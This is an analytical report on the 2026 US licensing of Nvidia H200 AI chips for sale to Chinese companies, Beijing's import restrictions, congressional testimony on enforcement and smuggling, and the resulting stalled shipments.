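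Newspapers reported different figures for ByteDance's 2026 chip budget. The South China Morning Post reported that it planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips if H200 sales went ahead, up from 85 billion in 2025. Rajan of Reuters converted the 100 billion yuan to $14.29 billion, which would buy about 530,000 H200s if ByteDance bought nothing else. The Financial Times reported planned spending of 85 billion yuan on AI processors in 2026, out of total capital spending of 160 billion. The two figures may be compatible, since the Financial Times's sources said ByteDance could raise its spending sharply if it had unrestricted access to the H200.

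ByteDance planned to start with a much smaller order. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B* cites a Financial Times report of a preliminary order of 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each. That would cost $400 million, less than 3 percent of the $14.29 billion.

Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, compared with 1.2 million for eight H20s. Buyers would pay 25 percent more for what Reuters' sources called six times the performance. The sixfold figure must refer mainly to computing speed, not memory bandwidth, so the H200 was a bargain for training models but less obviously one for running them.

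Chinese companies could also buy H200s on the grey market, where dealers sell chips without Nvidia's authorization, but a module there cost more than 1.75 million yuan. Chinese chipmakers had products that rivaled the H20 but nothing equivalent to the H200, so the H200 was harder for Beijing to refuse than the H20 had been.

### Payment in advance

Nvidia required Chinese customers to pay for H200 chips in full when they ordered, according to two people briefed on the terms and cited in Reuters' *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* on 8 January. Under those terms, customers could not then cancel, get a refund or change the configuration. In special cases, Nvidia would accept commercial insurance or a pledge of assets instead of cash. It had previously asked Chinese customers for advance payment but had sometimes accepted a deposit.

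Nvidia had good reason to want such terms. According to its annual report, the H20 ban led to a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, and the licenses that followed brought in only about $60 million.

Nvidia denied the Reuters story on 13 January. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients* quotes an email in which a spokesperson wrote, "We do not require upfront payment," and added that Nvidia would never make customers pay for products they did not receive. Nvidia also disputed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that some Chinese server manufacturers had already placed non-refundable orders. Nobody published a contract, so it is unclear who was right. Nvidia may have discussed strict terms with some customers and then dropped those terms.

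The reported terms would have put a lot of money at risk. Suppose a company ordered 10,000 H200s:

10,000 chips × $27,000 = $270 million

If the United States then refused the license, the company would have paid $270 million for chips Nvidia could not legally send it. If the United States granted the license but China blocked the chips, the company would own chips it could not use in its Chinese data centers. It might recover some of the money by reselling them elsewhere, although US export controls would limit where they could go. With a 20 percent deposit, the company would have risked $54 million, and under the terms Nvidia described, it would have lost only time.

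The grey-market price gives a rough idea of how confident a buyer had to be. Ten thousand chips make up 1,250 modules, so buying from Nvidia would save at least 310 million yuan, or about $45 million. But if the buyer expected to lose the whole payment whenever either government refused, it had to allow for that risk in the price:

Expected cost per delivered module = 1.5 million yuan ÷ probability that both governments agree

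The result is below 1.75 million yuan only if the probability is above about 86 percent. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the buyer could not resell the chips and ignores the legal risks and poorer support of grey-market hardware. Still, few buyers in January could have been 86 percent sure that both governments would allow the purchase.

### Beijing's instructions, week by week

Chinese officials had been debating since December whether to allow H200 imports. They worried that easy access to foreign chips would slow the domestic industry's growth, and one proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. Huang said on 6 January that he did not expect Beijing to announce a decision. "It's just going to be purchase orders," he told reporters in Las Vegas, as quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders, not formal declaration, will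 signal Chinese approval*.

Within a day or so, news came instead that officials had asked some companies to stop ordering, as Nusca (2026) relayed in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*. According to The Decoder's summary, The Information reported that Beijing wanted to prevent stockpiling while it worked out the import terms. The pause looked temporary, since Bloomberg reported on 8 January that China expected to approve imports for commercial use as soon as that quarter, though not for the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned companies.

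Beijing then hardened its position. On 13 January, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security posted its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips were not permitted to enter China. Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* quotes one person as saying the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

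The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measures were permanent. Reuters could not establish whether the measures applied to existing orders or only to new ones. According to The Information, Beijing would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Officials had not defined "necessary". The Decoder thought they had probably left it vague so that they could relax the restriction later if Chinese AI models fell behind.

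Even a company that considered its purchase necessary might have had its chips held up at customs, and under the reported payment terms it would already have paid for them.

Two weeks later Beijing made an exception for its largest internet companies. On 28 January, during a visit by Huang to China, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were waiting for permission. On 30 January Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* reported that the AI developer DeepSeek had permission too. China's industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was still deciding the conditions of the approvals.

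At $27,000 each, 400,000 chips would cost $10.8 billion. CNAS had estimated that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so these imports would have added about as much computing power as domestic production. But they were only about a fifth of the 2 million chips companies reportedly wanted.

MERICS, a German institute that studies China, explains the approvals as a compromise in its comment *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. Beijing let a few developers of large models buy Nvidia chips because Chinese ones were not plentiful or powerful enough for them. It steered smaller companies with less pressing needs toward the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon. MERICS adds that the general uncertainty also helped these suppliers, so Beijing had less to lose from a delay than the internet companies did.

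McGuire had argued that Beijing refused the H20 to get Washington to allow sales of a better chip. The approvals in late January fit that reading, but the near-ban two weeks earlier fits it less well, unless Beijing was still bargaining. MERICS's explanation accounts for both, since Beijing could want a limited number of H200s for its best AI developers without wanting everyone to buy them.

### What counted as an order

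When Huang arrived in Taipei on 29 January, he called the Reuters report of the approvals "fake news" and said that Nvidia had received no formal purchase orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). He said Beijing was still deciding.

Reuters could have been right even though there were no orders. A ministry could have told ByteDance that it could buy the chips before ByteDance placed an order, and Nvidia might not have heard about it. One of Reuters' sources had said that customers were not yet turning their approvals into purchase orders because the licenses were too restrictive. In The Standard's version of the story, *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, this comes right after a sentence about China's conditions, so "licenses" probably means the Chinese approvals. It could also mean the American licenses,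 whose terms Nvidia was then disputing.

Huang's statement is harder to reconcile with the 2 million chips that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered in December. Those "orders" were presumably requests or informal commitments that Nvidia used to plan production. The server manufacturers' reported non-refundable orders would contradict his statement, but Nvidia denied taking payment for undelivered chips.

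In Taipei, Huang said that "the actual license" was being finalized and that he hoped "also the Chinese government" would allow the sale. The word "also" suggests that he meant the American license and was waiting for both governments. His remarks caused some confusion about whose permission was missing, and Business Recorder's *Nvidia's CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026) attributes the unfinished license to China in its headline.

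In early February, Nvidia's Chinese customers were still holding back orders until they knew whether licenses would come and on what conditions, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters. A company that ordered then would have committed to a purchase before either government had settled the terms. American officials might require it to identify its cloud customers, and Chinese officials might require it to buy domestic chips as well. If it had to spend as much on domestic chips as on H200s, for example, its total bill would be double that of the H200s alone, though it might have wanted some of the domestic chips anyway.

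Digital Watch's *US security process delays Nvidia chip sales* reports that Chinese companies were making alternative plans to secure AI chips. ByteDance was already spending billions to lease data centers abroad, where it could legally use Nvidia's most advanced hardware. It could therefore hold out for better terms more easily than a company that had to run everything in China.

The wait also made Huang's test for Beijing's approval less useful. He had said purchase orders would show that companies were able to place them. But if companies were holding back because of American license conditions, the lack of orders was weak evidence of what Beijing would allow.

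### Suppliers stop and Nvidia moves on

Nvidia had started preparing for Chinese sales before either government gave final permission. In December it asked TSMC to make more H200s, with work to begin in the second quarter of 2026, and in early January Huang said the company had "fired up our supply chain". Nvidia planned to make the first deliveries from stock, sending 40,000 to 80,000 chips before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February.

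The Financial Times reported that suppliers of H200 parts, such as printed circuit boards, had been working around the clock for deliveries planned for as early as March, but paused production after Chinese customs blocked the chip. Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on two people with knowledge of the matter (*Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*, 2026). The report concerned parts suppliers, not TSMC's production of the chip itself, although some headlines described a halt in H200 output.

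A shortage of H200s cannot explain why the approved companies did not order. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock, well above the 400,000 that Beijing had approved for the first three companies.

The Financial Times reported on 5 March that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the manufacturing capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware. Reuters' *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 output, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* took this as a sign that Nvidia did not expect meaningful H200 sales in China soon. Less than two weeks later, Huang announced that Nvidia was restarting production.

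Nvidia's accounts do not show how much the unsold H200s cost it. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that its inventories more than doubled in a year, from $10.1 billion to $21.4 billion on 25 January 2026. But that figure covers all the company's products, and sales of Blackwell were growing fast. Nvidia values inventory at cost or expected selling price, whichever is lower, so multiplying 700,000 chips by the Chinese price would not give the H200s' share of the total either.

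In the filing, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $78 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-center computing revenue from China. Selling 400,000 H200s would have added $10.8 billion, but Nvidia did not need those sales to keep growing. It therefore had less reason to accept license conditions that it thought would not work, even though Huang had lobbied hard for the sales.

### Washington's terms or Beijing's policy?

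In late January, Reuters called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier to shipments. A few days later, the Financial Times put more weight on the American review. Both may have been right at the time, because Beijing had eased its position for the largest buyers while the American license terms remained unsettled.

Beijing's policy is enough to explain why Chinese companies placed no orders in the second half of January. Officials had told them not to buy, and customs would have stopped the chips even if Washington had issued generous licenses. American permission had not guaranteed sales of the H20 either. Beijing's policy is also enough to explain the lack of orders in February from companies other than the four with conditional approval.

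American terms probably mattered more to those four after 28 January. Their government had agreed in principle, they wanted the chips and Nvidia had enough in stock. But they still lacked an American license, and Nvidia had not accepted the conditions drafted for ByteDance's. Beijing had not finished setting its conditions either, so the four might not have ordered at once even with an acceptable American license. In late February, Nvidia told investors that it still did not know whether China would allow any imports.

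The evidence about the buyers' motives is thin because it comes from unnamed people, and none of the four companies publicly explained why it had not ordered. Chinese companies also had a reason to talk about Washington's delays rather than Beijing's, since criticizing their own government could be risky. Huang had the opposite incentive because he needed Washington to finish the licenses. In Taipei, he praised its decision to allow the sales and said the choice was now China's.

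Events in March support the view that American licenses made a difference. Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026) reports that Huang said on 17 March that Nvidia had licenses for many Chinese customers and had received purchase orders from many of them. The orders could also have depended on Beijing quietly changing its conditions between January and March. Despite the orders, Beijing continued to hold back imports of the chips in the following months.

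## 24 and 25 February 2026: testimony of no sales and Nvidia's first small license

On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. The next day Nvidia said that the US government had licensed a small number. Both statements can be true, because a license only permits a sale. But some news outlets reported that the official also said the government had not approved any sales, which is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's announcement.

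### The question and the answer

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's subcommittee on South and Central Asia held the hearing on export control enforcement. The only listed witness was Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked him how many H200s had been sold. He replied, "My understanding is that none so far," according to Alper of Reuters.

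The meaning of "none" depends on the question Peters was asked, and reports differ on what it was. In Channels TV's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chip Not Yet Sold In China*, the question was how many H200s Nvidia had sold to Chinese end users, and Peters's answer includes the word "sold". In Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), Kamlager-Dove asked how many the government had approved for sale, although the headline and opening sentence are about sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* relied on Bloomberg and reported that the department had yet to approve any sale. The headline of DIGITIMES Asia's *US says no H200s were cleared for China since Trump's go-ahead* is also about approvals.

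It is safer to read Peters as talking about sales. All the accounts are compatible with that, and Nvidia confirmed the next day that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China. Nvidia's annual report dates the license to February but does not give the day, so "none approved" was wrong if officials issued it before the hearing and right if they issued it that evening or the following day.

Peters may not have known about the license. He ran enforcement, while other BIS officials handled license applications, which might explain why he gave only his "understanding". His written testimony does not mention the H200.

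In the published accounts, he also did not explain the lack of sales. Alper wrote that shipments were stalled over "guardrails built into the process", but that was the reporter's explanation. The testimony is therefore good evidence that the chips had not been sold by late February, but it does not show whether Washington, Beijing or the buyers were responsible.

### The first license

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, spoke to investors about 27 hours after the hearing was due to begin. In the company's transcript, *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), she says the US government had approved "small amounts" of H200 products for customers based in China. Nvidia had not earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let any in.

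Nvidia's annual report describes a single license covering "specific China-based customers". Nvidia did not name the customers or say how many chips they could buy, so it is unclear whether ByteDance was among them. Three weeks earlier, Nvidia had still been disputing the know-your-customer condition on ByteDance's license. The annual report does not specify whether the new license contained such a condition, but it does mention the inspection in the United States and the resulting tariff.

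At least one application had therefore made it through the interagency review. But a license is only one of the steps between Trump's announcement and money in Nvidia's accounts. Here is how the others stood at the end of 25 February:

| Step | Who has to act | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for export | US government | One license, for small amounts |
| Order | Chinese customer | None by late January, according to Huang; Kress gave no update |
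| Testing and tariff | Nvidia, a laboratory and US customs | No announcement |
| Shipment | Nvidia | No announcement; Reuters called shipments stalled |
| Import into China | Chinese government | Nvidia did not know whether it would allow any |
| Sale | Nvidia and the customer | None, according to Peters |
| Revenue | Nvidia | None |

Payment is missing from the table because neither Peters nor Kress mentioned it. Companies normally record revenue when they hand over the goods, so a Chinese customer could have paid a deposit without adding to Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could also deliver chips and record the revenue before being paid. Its customers were taking about 51 days to pay on average, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. Kress's statement rules out completed sales that Nvidia had booked, but not advance payments. In January, Nvidia had denied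 requiring them.

Nvidia's experience with the H20 had already shown that a license could bring in little revenue. The company earned $60 million under its H20 licenses, which would pay for only about 2,800 chips at the reported price. Investors seem to have been cautious about the H200 license too. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares were little changed in after-hours trading.

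No official confirmed to Congress that any H200s had reached China until July, when Kessler, who runs BIS, put the number at "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

### What Nvidia left out of its forecast

Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, for the quarter ending in late April. This forecast, like the one for the previous quarter, excluded data-center computing revenue from China, which covers AI chips such as the H200 but not gaming chips or networking equipment.

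Nvidia still had $19.7 billion in revenue from China in the financial year that ended on 25 January, down from $25 billion the year before, according to *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (Ma, 2026). China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from about 19 percent to 9 percent. Some of the $19.7 billion would have come from sales before the April 2025 ban on the H20. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero, which can only refer to AI chips.

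Ma attributes the exclusion to regulatory uncertainty. That fits Kress's remark about imports, since Nvidia could not predict what Chinese customs would do. Nvidia also had only two months left in the quarter to take orders, get the chips tested in the United States and deliver them.

The first license probably would not have changed the forecast much even if Beijing had welcomed the chips. The forecast's 2 percent margin is $1.56 billion, or the price of about 58,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Nvidia could have sold fewer than that and stayed within its forecast range.

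Kress still argued for access to the market. She said Chinese chipmakers had raised money through recent stock market listings and could disrupt the global AI industry in the long term. She wanted American companies to supply every commercial developer, including those in China.

Another of Kress's remarks was less helpful to that case. She said that even Hopper chips were "sold out in the cloud", meaning that customers had rented all the available capacity. The January rule required Nvidia to certify that Chinese sales would not delay American orders, and IFP later found only weak evidence that selling the existing stock of H200s would delay them. Fully booked Hoppers suggest that American demand for them might have been stronger than Nvidia's falling Hopper sales implied. But companies that rent Hoppers by the hour do not necessarily want to buy them, so her remark gives a reason to question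 the certification but does not prove that it would have been false.

### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

Huizenga, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing with a story about chips that had reached China without a license. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), published the previous day, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official believed the chips were in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia and that the company would remove technical signs that it had used them.

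The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. Huizenga nevertheless called the chips "illegally smuggled" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

He had some support for this from a December report by The Information, which cited unnamed sources and is summarized in Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The sources said smugglers used data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell Blackwells. Once the installed chips had passed an inspection by server equipment companies, the smugglers reportedly dismantled the systems and shipped them to China. If this account is accurate, inspections may not be enough to enforce the H200 conditions, because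 an inspection only shows where the chips are on that day.

McGuire told Reuters that if leading Chinese AI companies were "brazenly violating" export controls, the United States could not expect them to obey conditions against helping the military. Khan thought companies were smuggling Blackwells because China was so short of its own chips, and that H200 approvals would therefore be a "lifeline".

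McGuire's argument is strongest for DeepSeek itself, which in January had received Beijing's conditional permission to buy H200s. The official would not say how the allegation might affect the American decision on that purchase. The argument is weaker for other buyers such as ByteDance, which, unlike a smuggler, would have a license to lose. Such a company would have told the US government where its H200s were and would probably want to buy more.

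Even so, the threat of losing a license deters violations only if the government is likely to discover them. Huizenga pointed out that the government had learned of Huawei's secret supply from TSMC, enough for 1.5 million of Huawei's best AI chips, only because a technology blog found out and told BIS.

When Huizenga asked about smuggling, Peters replied, "Yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," and called it one of his top priorities. The published accounts of his testimony include no estimate of the scale of the smuggling. Huizenga cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

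Kamlager-Dove blamed the administration for making the problem worse. She said that BIS had gutted the office that worked with foreign governments, stopped helping other countries identify and prosecute illegal diversion, ended regular training for exporters, and canceled its annual conference on the rules (Office of Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). The loss of foreign cooperation would matter most for smuggling through third countries, as in The Information's account, and less for licensed H200s, which had to go from the United States to a known customer in China.

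### The enforcement budget

Peters's division had $87 million in fiscal 2025 to cover all American exports with both civilian and military uses, not just AI chips. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $68.1 billion, so on average it took in $87 million in less than three hours.

The division brought in more money than it spent. Peters counted $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total of $278 million is over three times the division's budget. IANS's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* (2026) compares the same total with funding of about $191 million, which is probably BIS's entire budget.

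Peters wrote that resources were "spread thin". The administration had asked Congress to increase the division's funding by 123 percent, to about $194 million if the increase was from the 2025 figure. Huizenga said the House had supported a 77 percent increase for BIS, mostly for enforcement, but the Senate had agreed to only 23 percent. In July, Kessler defended a request for another $215 million for the bureau and called its enforcement unit overburdened, Legis1 reports.

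More funding would help BIS enforce the H200 conditions only if the bureau spent some of the money on monitoring licensed buyers. Peters expected new funding to bring better oversight of licensed trade abroad, more investigations and more contact with companies. But the AI chip cases he cited involved smuggling and unlicensed exports, and he did not describe how BIS would do the separate work of checking whether a Chinese cloud provider screens its customers.

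### Would penalties deter anyone?

Peters told Congress that the maximum penalty, the greater of about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, was too low to deter violators. He contrasted it with the arms export law's maximum of about $1.2 million per transaction.

That contrast matters less for AI chips, because twice the value of a transaction exceeds $1.2 million once the transaction is worth more than $600,000, or about 22 H200s. A company that illegally exported thousands of chips would already face a far larger penalty than the $1.2 million in Peters's comparison.

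Two weeks before the hearing, BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, over illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. Peters called the amount the statutory maximum, which implies that the exports were worth about $126 million. BIS had also fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting controlled technology to blacklisted companies.

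During questioning, Peters suggested that penalties could start at four times the value of the transaction. For a sale of 10,000 H200s, that would raise the maximum from $540 million to $1.08 billion. He also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations. This is a serious concern for the H200 because BIS would have trouble monitoring Chinese data centers and might depend on Nvidia to report violations.

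A penalty based on a multiple of the transaction's value may also do little to enforce conditions on remote access. Suppose a Chinese cloud provider bought its H200s legally, then rented a few of them to a military institute for $50,000. If BIS treated the rental as the unlawful transaction, four times its value would be $200,000, which is less than the fixed maximum of $374,000, so the fixed maximum would still apply. BIS might instead argue that the violation extended to the original sale, which would make the penalty much larger. It would then have to decide whether to pursue Nvidia, which might have known nothing about the rental, or a Chinese company with few American assets to seize.

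Both subcommittee leaders had bills to strengthen enforcement. Kamlager-Dove's would add officers to check on American goods abroad, and Huizenga's Chip Security Act would promote technology and security practices to prevent smuggling. In late April the full committee advanced a bipartisan package of export control bills that included enforcement measures, but TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Alert* (2026) described the package's prospects as uncertain.

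## March to July 2026: Washington issues licenses and Beijing holds back imports

Between March and July, the Commerce Department licensed Chinese companies to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s and comparable AMD chips, but almost none reached China. Although American officials kept adding limits, the Chinese government's reluctance to let its companies buy the chips became the larger obstacle.

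### A cap for each customer

In early March, American officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for any one Chinese company. Hawkins and King reported in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* that purchases of AMD's competing chip would count toward the same limit. The administration had already settled on a ceiling of about one million chips for China as a whole, far fewer than Nvidia had first proposed.

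At the reported price of $27,000 each, 75,000 H200s would cost about $2 billion and fill a mid-sized data center of roughly 100 megawatts. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted more than twice as many. The per-customer cap prevented any one company from taking the whole national allowance and building one of the world's largest supercomputers. It also meant Nvidia would need at least 14 customers buying the maximum to sell a million chips, but most of the chips in the pending applications were for a few large internet companies.

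Such a cap is easier to enforce than a promise about who will use the chips, because officials can count shipments before they leave the United States. But officials also have to decide what counts as one customer, and later figures for Tencent made that look harder than it sounds.

Most of the license requests had been for chips to use outside China. Alibaba, for example, wanted to put H200s in Malaysian data centers. Such requests still faced a presumption of denial under the January rule, and it was unclear whether the companies would apply for as many chips to use in China.

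Nvidia, increasingly frustrated, accused bureaucrats of undermining Trump's decision and at times complained that the conditions were onerous enough to deter Chinese companies from buying at all. Lutnick had not sounded enthusiastic about the sales. On a podcast in January, he attributed the case for them to Huang and said, "this is the president's deal".

### Huang says both governments have agreed

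Huang announced on 17 March that Nvidia had American licenses and Chinese purchase orders, and he told CNBC that the company had clearance from both governments, according to Freifeld, Cherney and Mo (2026). Their own source said Beijing had issued licenses for many customers.

Other people they asked were less sure. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics". A source at a Chinese company did not know whether the Chinese government had given final approval, but said Nvidia had told the company it could now place orders.

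A week later, MLex's *China clears Nvidia H200 shipments for Alibaba, Tencent as policy eases* (2026) reported that about 300,000 H200s had reached the Chinese border and were going through customs. This is hard to believe, because the chips would have cost about $8 billion, and Nvidia would have had to bring them through an American laboratory and pay roughly $2 billion in tariffs within weeks of getting its first license for "small amounts". Lutnick's testimony in April and Kessler's in July also contradict the report.

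### The Super Micro indictment

On 23 March Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick asking him to pause all active licenses for Nvidia's advanced chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Days earlier, prosecutors had indicted three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. According to the letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), prosecutors alleged that the three had conspired to export about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China, including H200s and the more powerful B200s, and that shell companies hid the real buyers.

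Banks and Warren argued that if Nvidia could not stop customers elsewhere from diverting its chips to China, it was "extremely implausible" that the company could control the use of chips it shipped there directly. They wanted BIS to check end users independently and in person before reauthorizing any license. They also asked Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had misled officials. In May 2025, Huang had told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

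The comparison with smuggling is imperfect because a licensed buyer could lose future orders. But under the know-your-customer condition, Nvidia would still depend on the buyer to tell it who else was using the chips.

The Commerce Department does not seem to have paused licenses for sales to China. Two months later it had approved about ten buyers, and in July reporters were still learning of new ones.

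### Lutnick's testimony and Coons's questions

On 22 April, at a Senate hearing on his department's budget, Lutnick gave a very different account from Huang's. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, asked him to stop chip sales that would help modernize China's military. He replied that the United States was not selling its best chips and that the Chinese "have not bought any as of today", according to Rev's transcript, *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*.

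Chris Coons, another Democrat, asked how many H200s Commerce had licensed, how many more it intended to license, and why Lutnick was confident that chips sold to a company like Alibaba would not reach the military. Lutnick gave no numbers and did not address the military question. He said Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips but that their central government had not let them buy any, because it wanted them to keep investing in the domestic industry. When Coons asked whether that meant no sales at all, Lutnick said that was his understanding.

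Lutnick's statement only partly contradicts Huang's. Huang had spoken of licenses and purchase orders, while Lutnick was speaking of completed sales, and a customer can delay or withdraw an order after placing it. The two men did disagree on whether Beijing had given permission.

Beijing may have changed its mind in the five weeks between the two statements. A source told Reuters in May that Chinese companies had pulled back after government guidance, which suggests they had been closer to buying before. Or Huang may have mistaken one ministry's approvals for a final decision, since buyers had received conditional approvals in January that did not lead to orders. The account of the Chinese company that had heard only from Nvidia is consistent with either explanation, but less consistent with Beijing having plainly told buyers to go ahead.

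Lutnick also had a reason to emphasize Beijing's role, since doing so let him reassure senators about sales his own department was licensing. Reuters reported after the hearing that disagreements over terms in both countries had held up shipments.

Coons wrote to Lutnick about the contradiction on 5 May. He asked Lutnick to tell him within a week how many H200s Commerce had licensed, how many more it planned to license, and how many Nvidia had shipped (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). Neither man appears to have published a reply.

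### About ten licensed buyers

On 14 May Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. The story, which Daily Sabah ran as *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, cites three unnamed people. Two of them said each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, so officials had evidently adopted the cap they were discussing in March.

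Commerce had also approved a handful of distributors, including the computer maker Lenovo and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Customers could buy from them or directly from Nvidia, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. Lenovo confirmed that it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's license.

Official figures became public only in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications by 11 May, the day before Coons's deadline. The total includes AMD's chips as well as H200s, and is about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Many of the requests were for use outside China, which may explain part of the difference.

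| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All buyers with Chinese ties | 879,868 |

Tencent's total is twice the reported cap. Officials may have treated its subsidiaries as separate customers, in which case the cap would do less to prevent one group from building a very large cluster. Or the figures may count some chips twice, for example if Tencent had permission to buy the same 75,000 from either Nvidia or a distributor.

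The total value of the licenses is also uncertain. In July, Legis1 put the approved licenses at roughly $10 billion, enough for about 370,000 H200s at $27,000 each. All 879,868 chips would cost nearly $24 billion at that price. Double counting could explain some of this difference too.

The licensing was probably slower than it needed to be. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* relays a Bloomberg report that BIS was short of staff and that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself. Approvals were taking months. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. That report came out in November and covered "recent months", so the two accounts may describe different parts of the year.

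### The summit and China's supply-chain review

The May licenses became public while Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi. People preparing the trip had told Hawkins and King in March that Trump hoped to reach an agreement there on H200 exports to nonmilitary companies. The White House had left Huang off the delegation, but Trump invited him at the last minute and picked him up in Alaska on the way. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, Huang wanted to get Beijing to accept the deliveries Washington had already licensed.

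It was unclear which American official was responsible for getting that agreement. At the April hearing, Lutnick had said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Greer led on trade with China, while he focused "on the rest of the world". When asked about the H200 in May, Bessent said it was a matter for the Commerce Department.

Sources told Reuters that pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or examine them closely. The State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security. One source said these had led officials across the government to try to find and eliminate foreign dependencies in critical technology infrastructure. A large purchase of Nvidia chips would create such a dependency.

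Beijing also had a security reason to refuse the chips, which had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25 percent. Chinese officials worried that the chips might be tampered with there or might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

Another Reuters source said that changes on the American side had partly caused the shift in China, but it was unclear what those changes were. The source may have meant new license conditions or something unrelated to the H200. Washington may therefore still have been contributing to the deadlock, even though it had issued the licenses.

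If Trump and Xi agreed on anything about the H200, it did not bring the chips in quickly. Almost eight weeks later, on 8 July, The Information reported that China was planning to let its largest AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy a limited number. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, summarized the restrictions:

- Imports could total "fewer than 200,000" chips, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year.
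- Companies could use the chips only for training, and would run their finished models on Chinese processors.
- The chips could process public data but not sensitive data such as information about Chinese customers.

By July, Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's. The planned imports were less than a quarter of the chips that BIS had licensed by May, and less than half of the 400,000 that Beijing had conditionally approved for three companies in January.

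Trivium China describes the policy as letting in just enough chips for Chinese labs to keep training competitive models, while leaving domestic chipmakers the inference market and limiting the competition they face in training. The H200 suits this policy because it improves on the H20 much more for training than for inference.

It also undercuts the White House's plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers would still train with Nvidia's software, but they would have to make their models run on Chinese chips to serve customers. Huawei would get many of the demanding users who could help it improve its software.

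Beijing's restriction of H200s to training could also make the American terms more burdensome. A cloud company that followed it would use all its H200s for training, the use that brings a model under the January rule's clauses on weights and algorithms.

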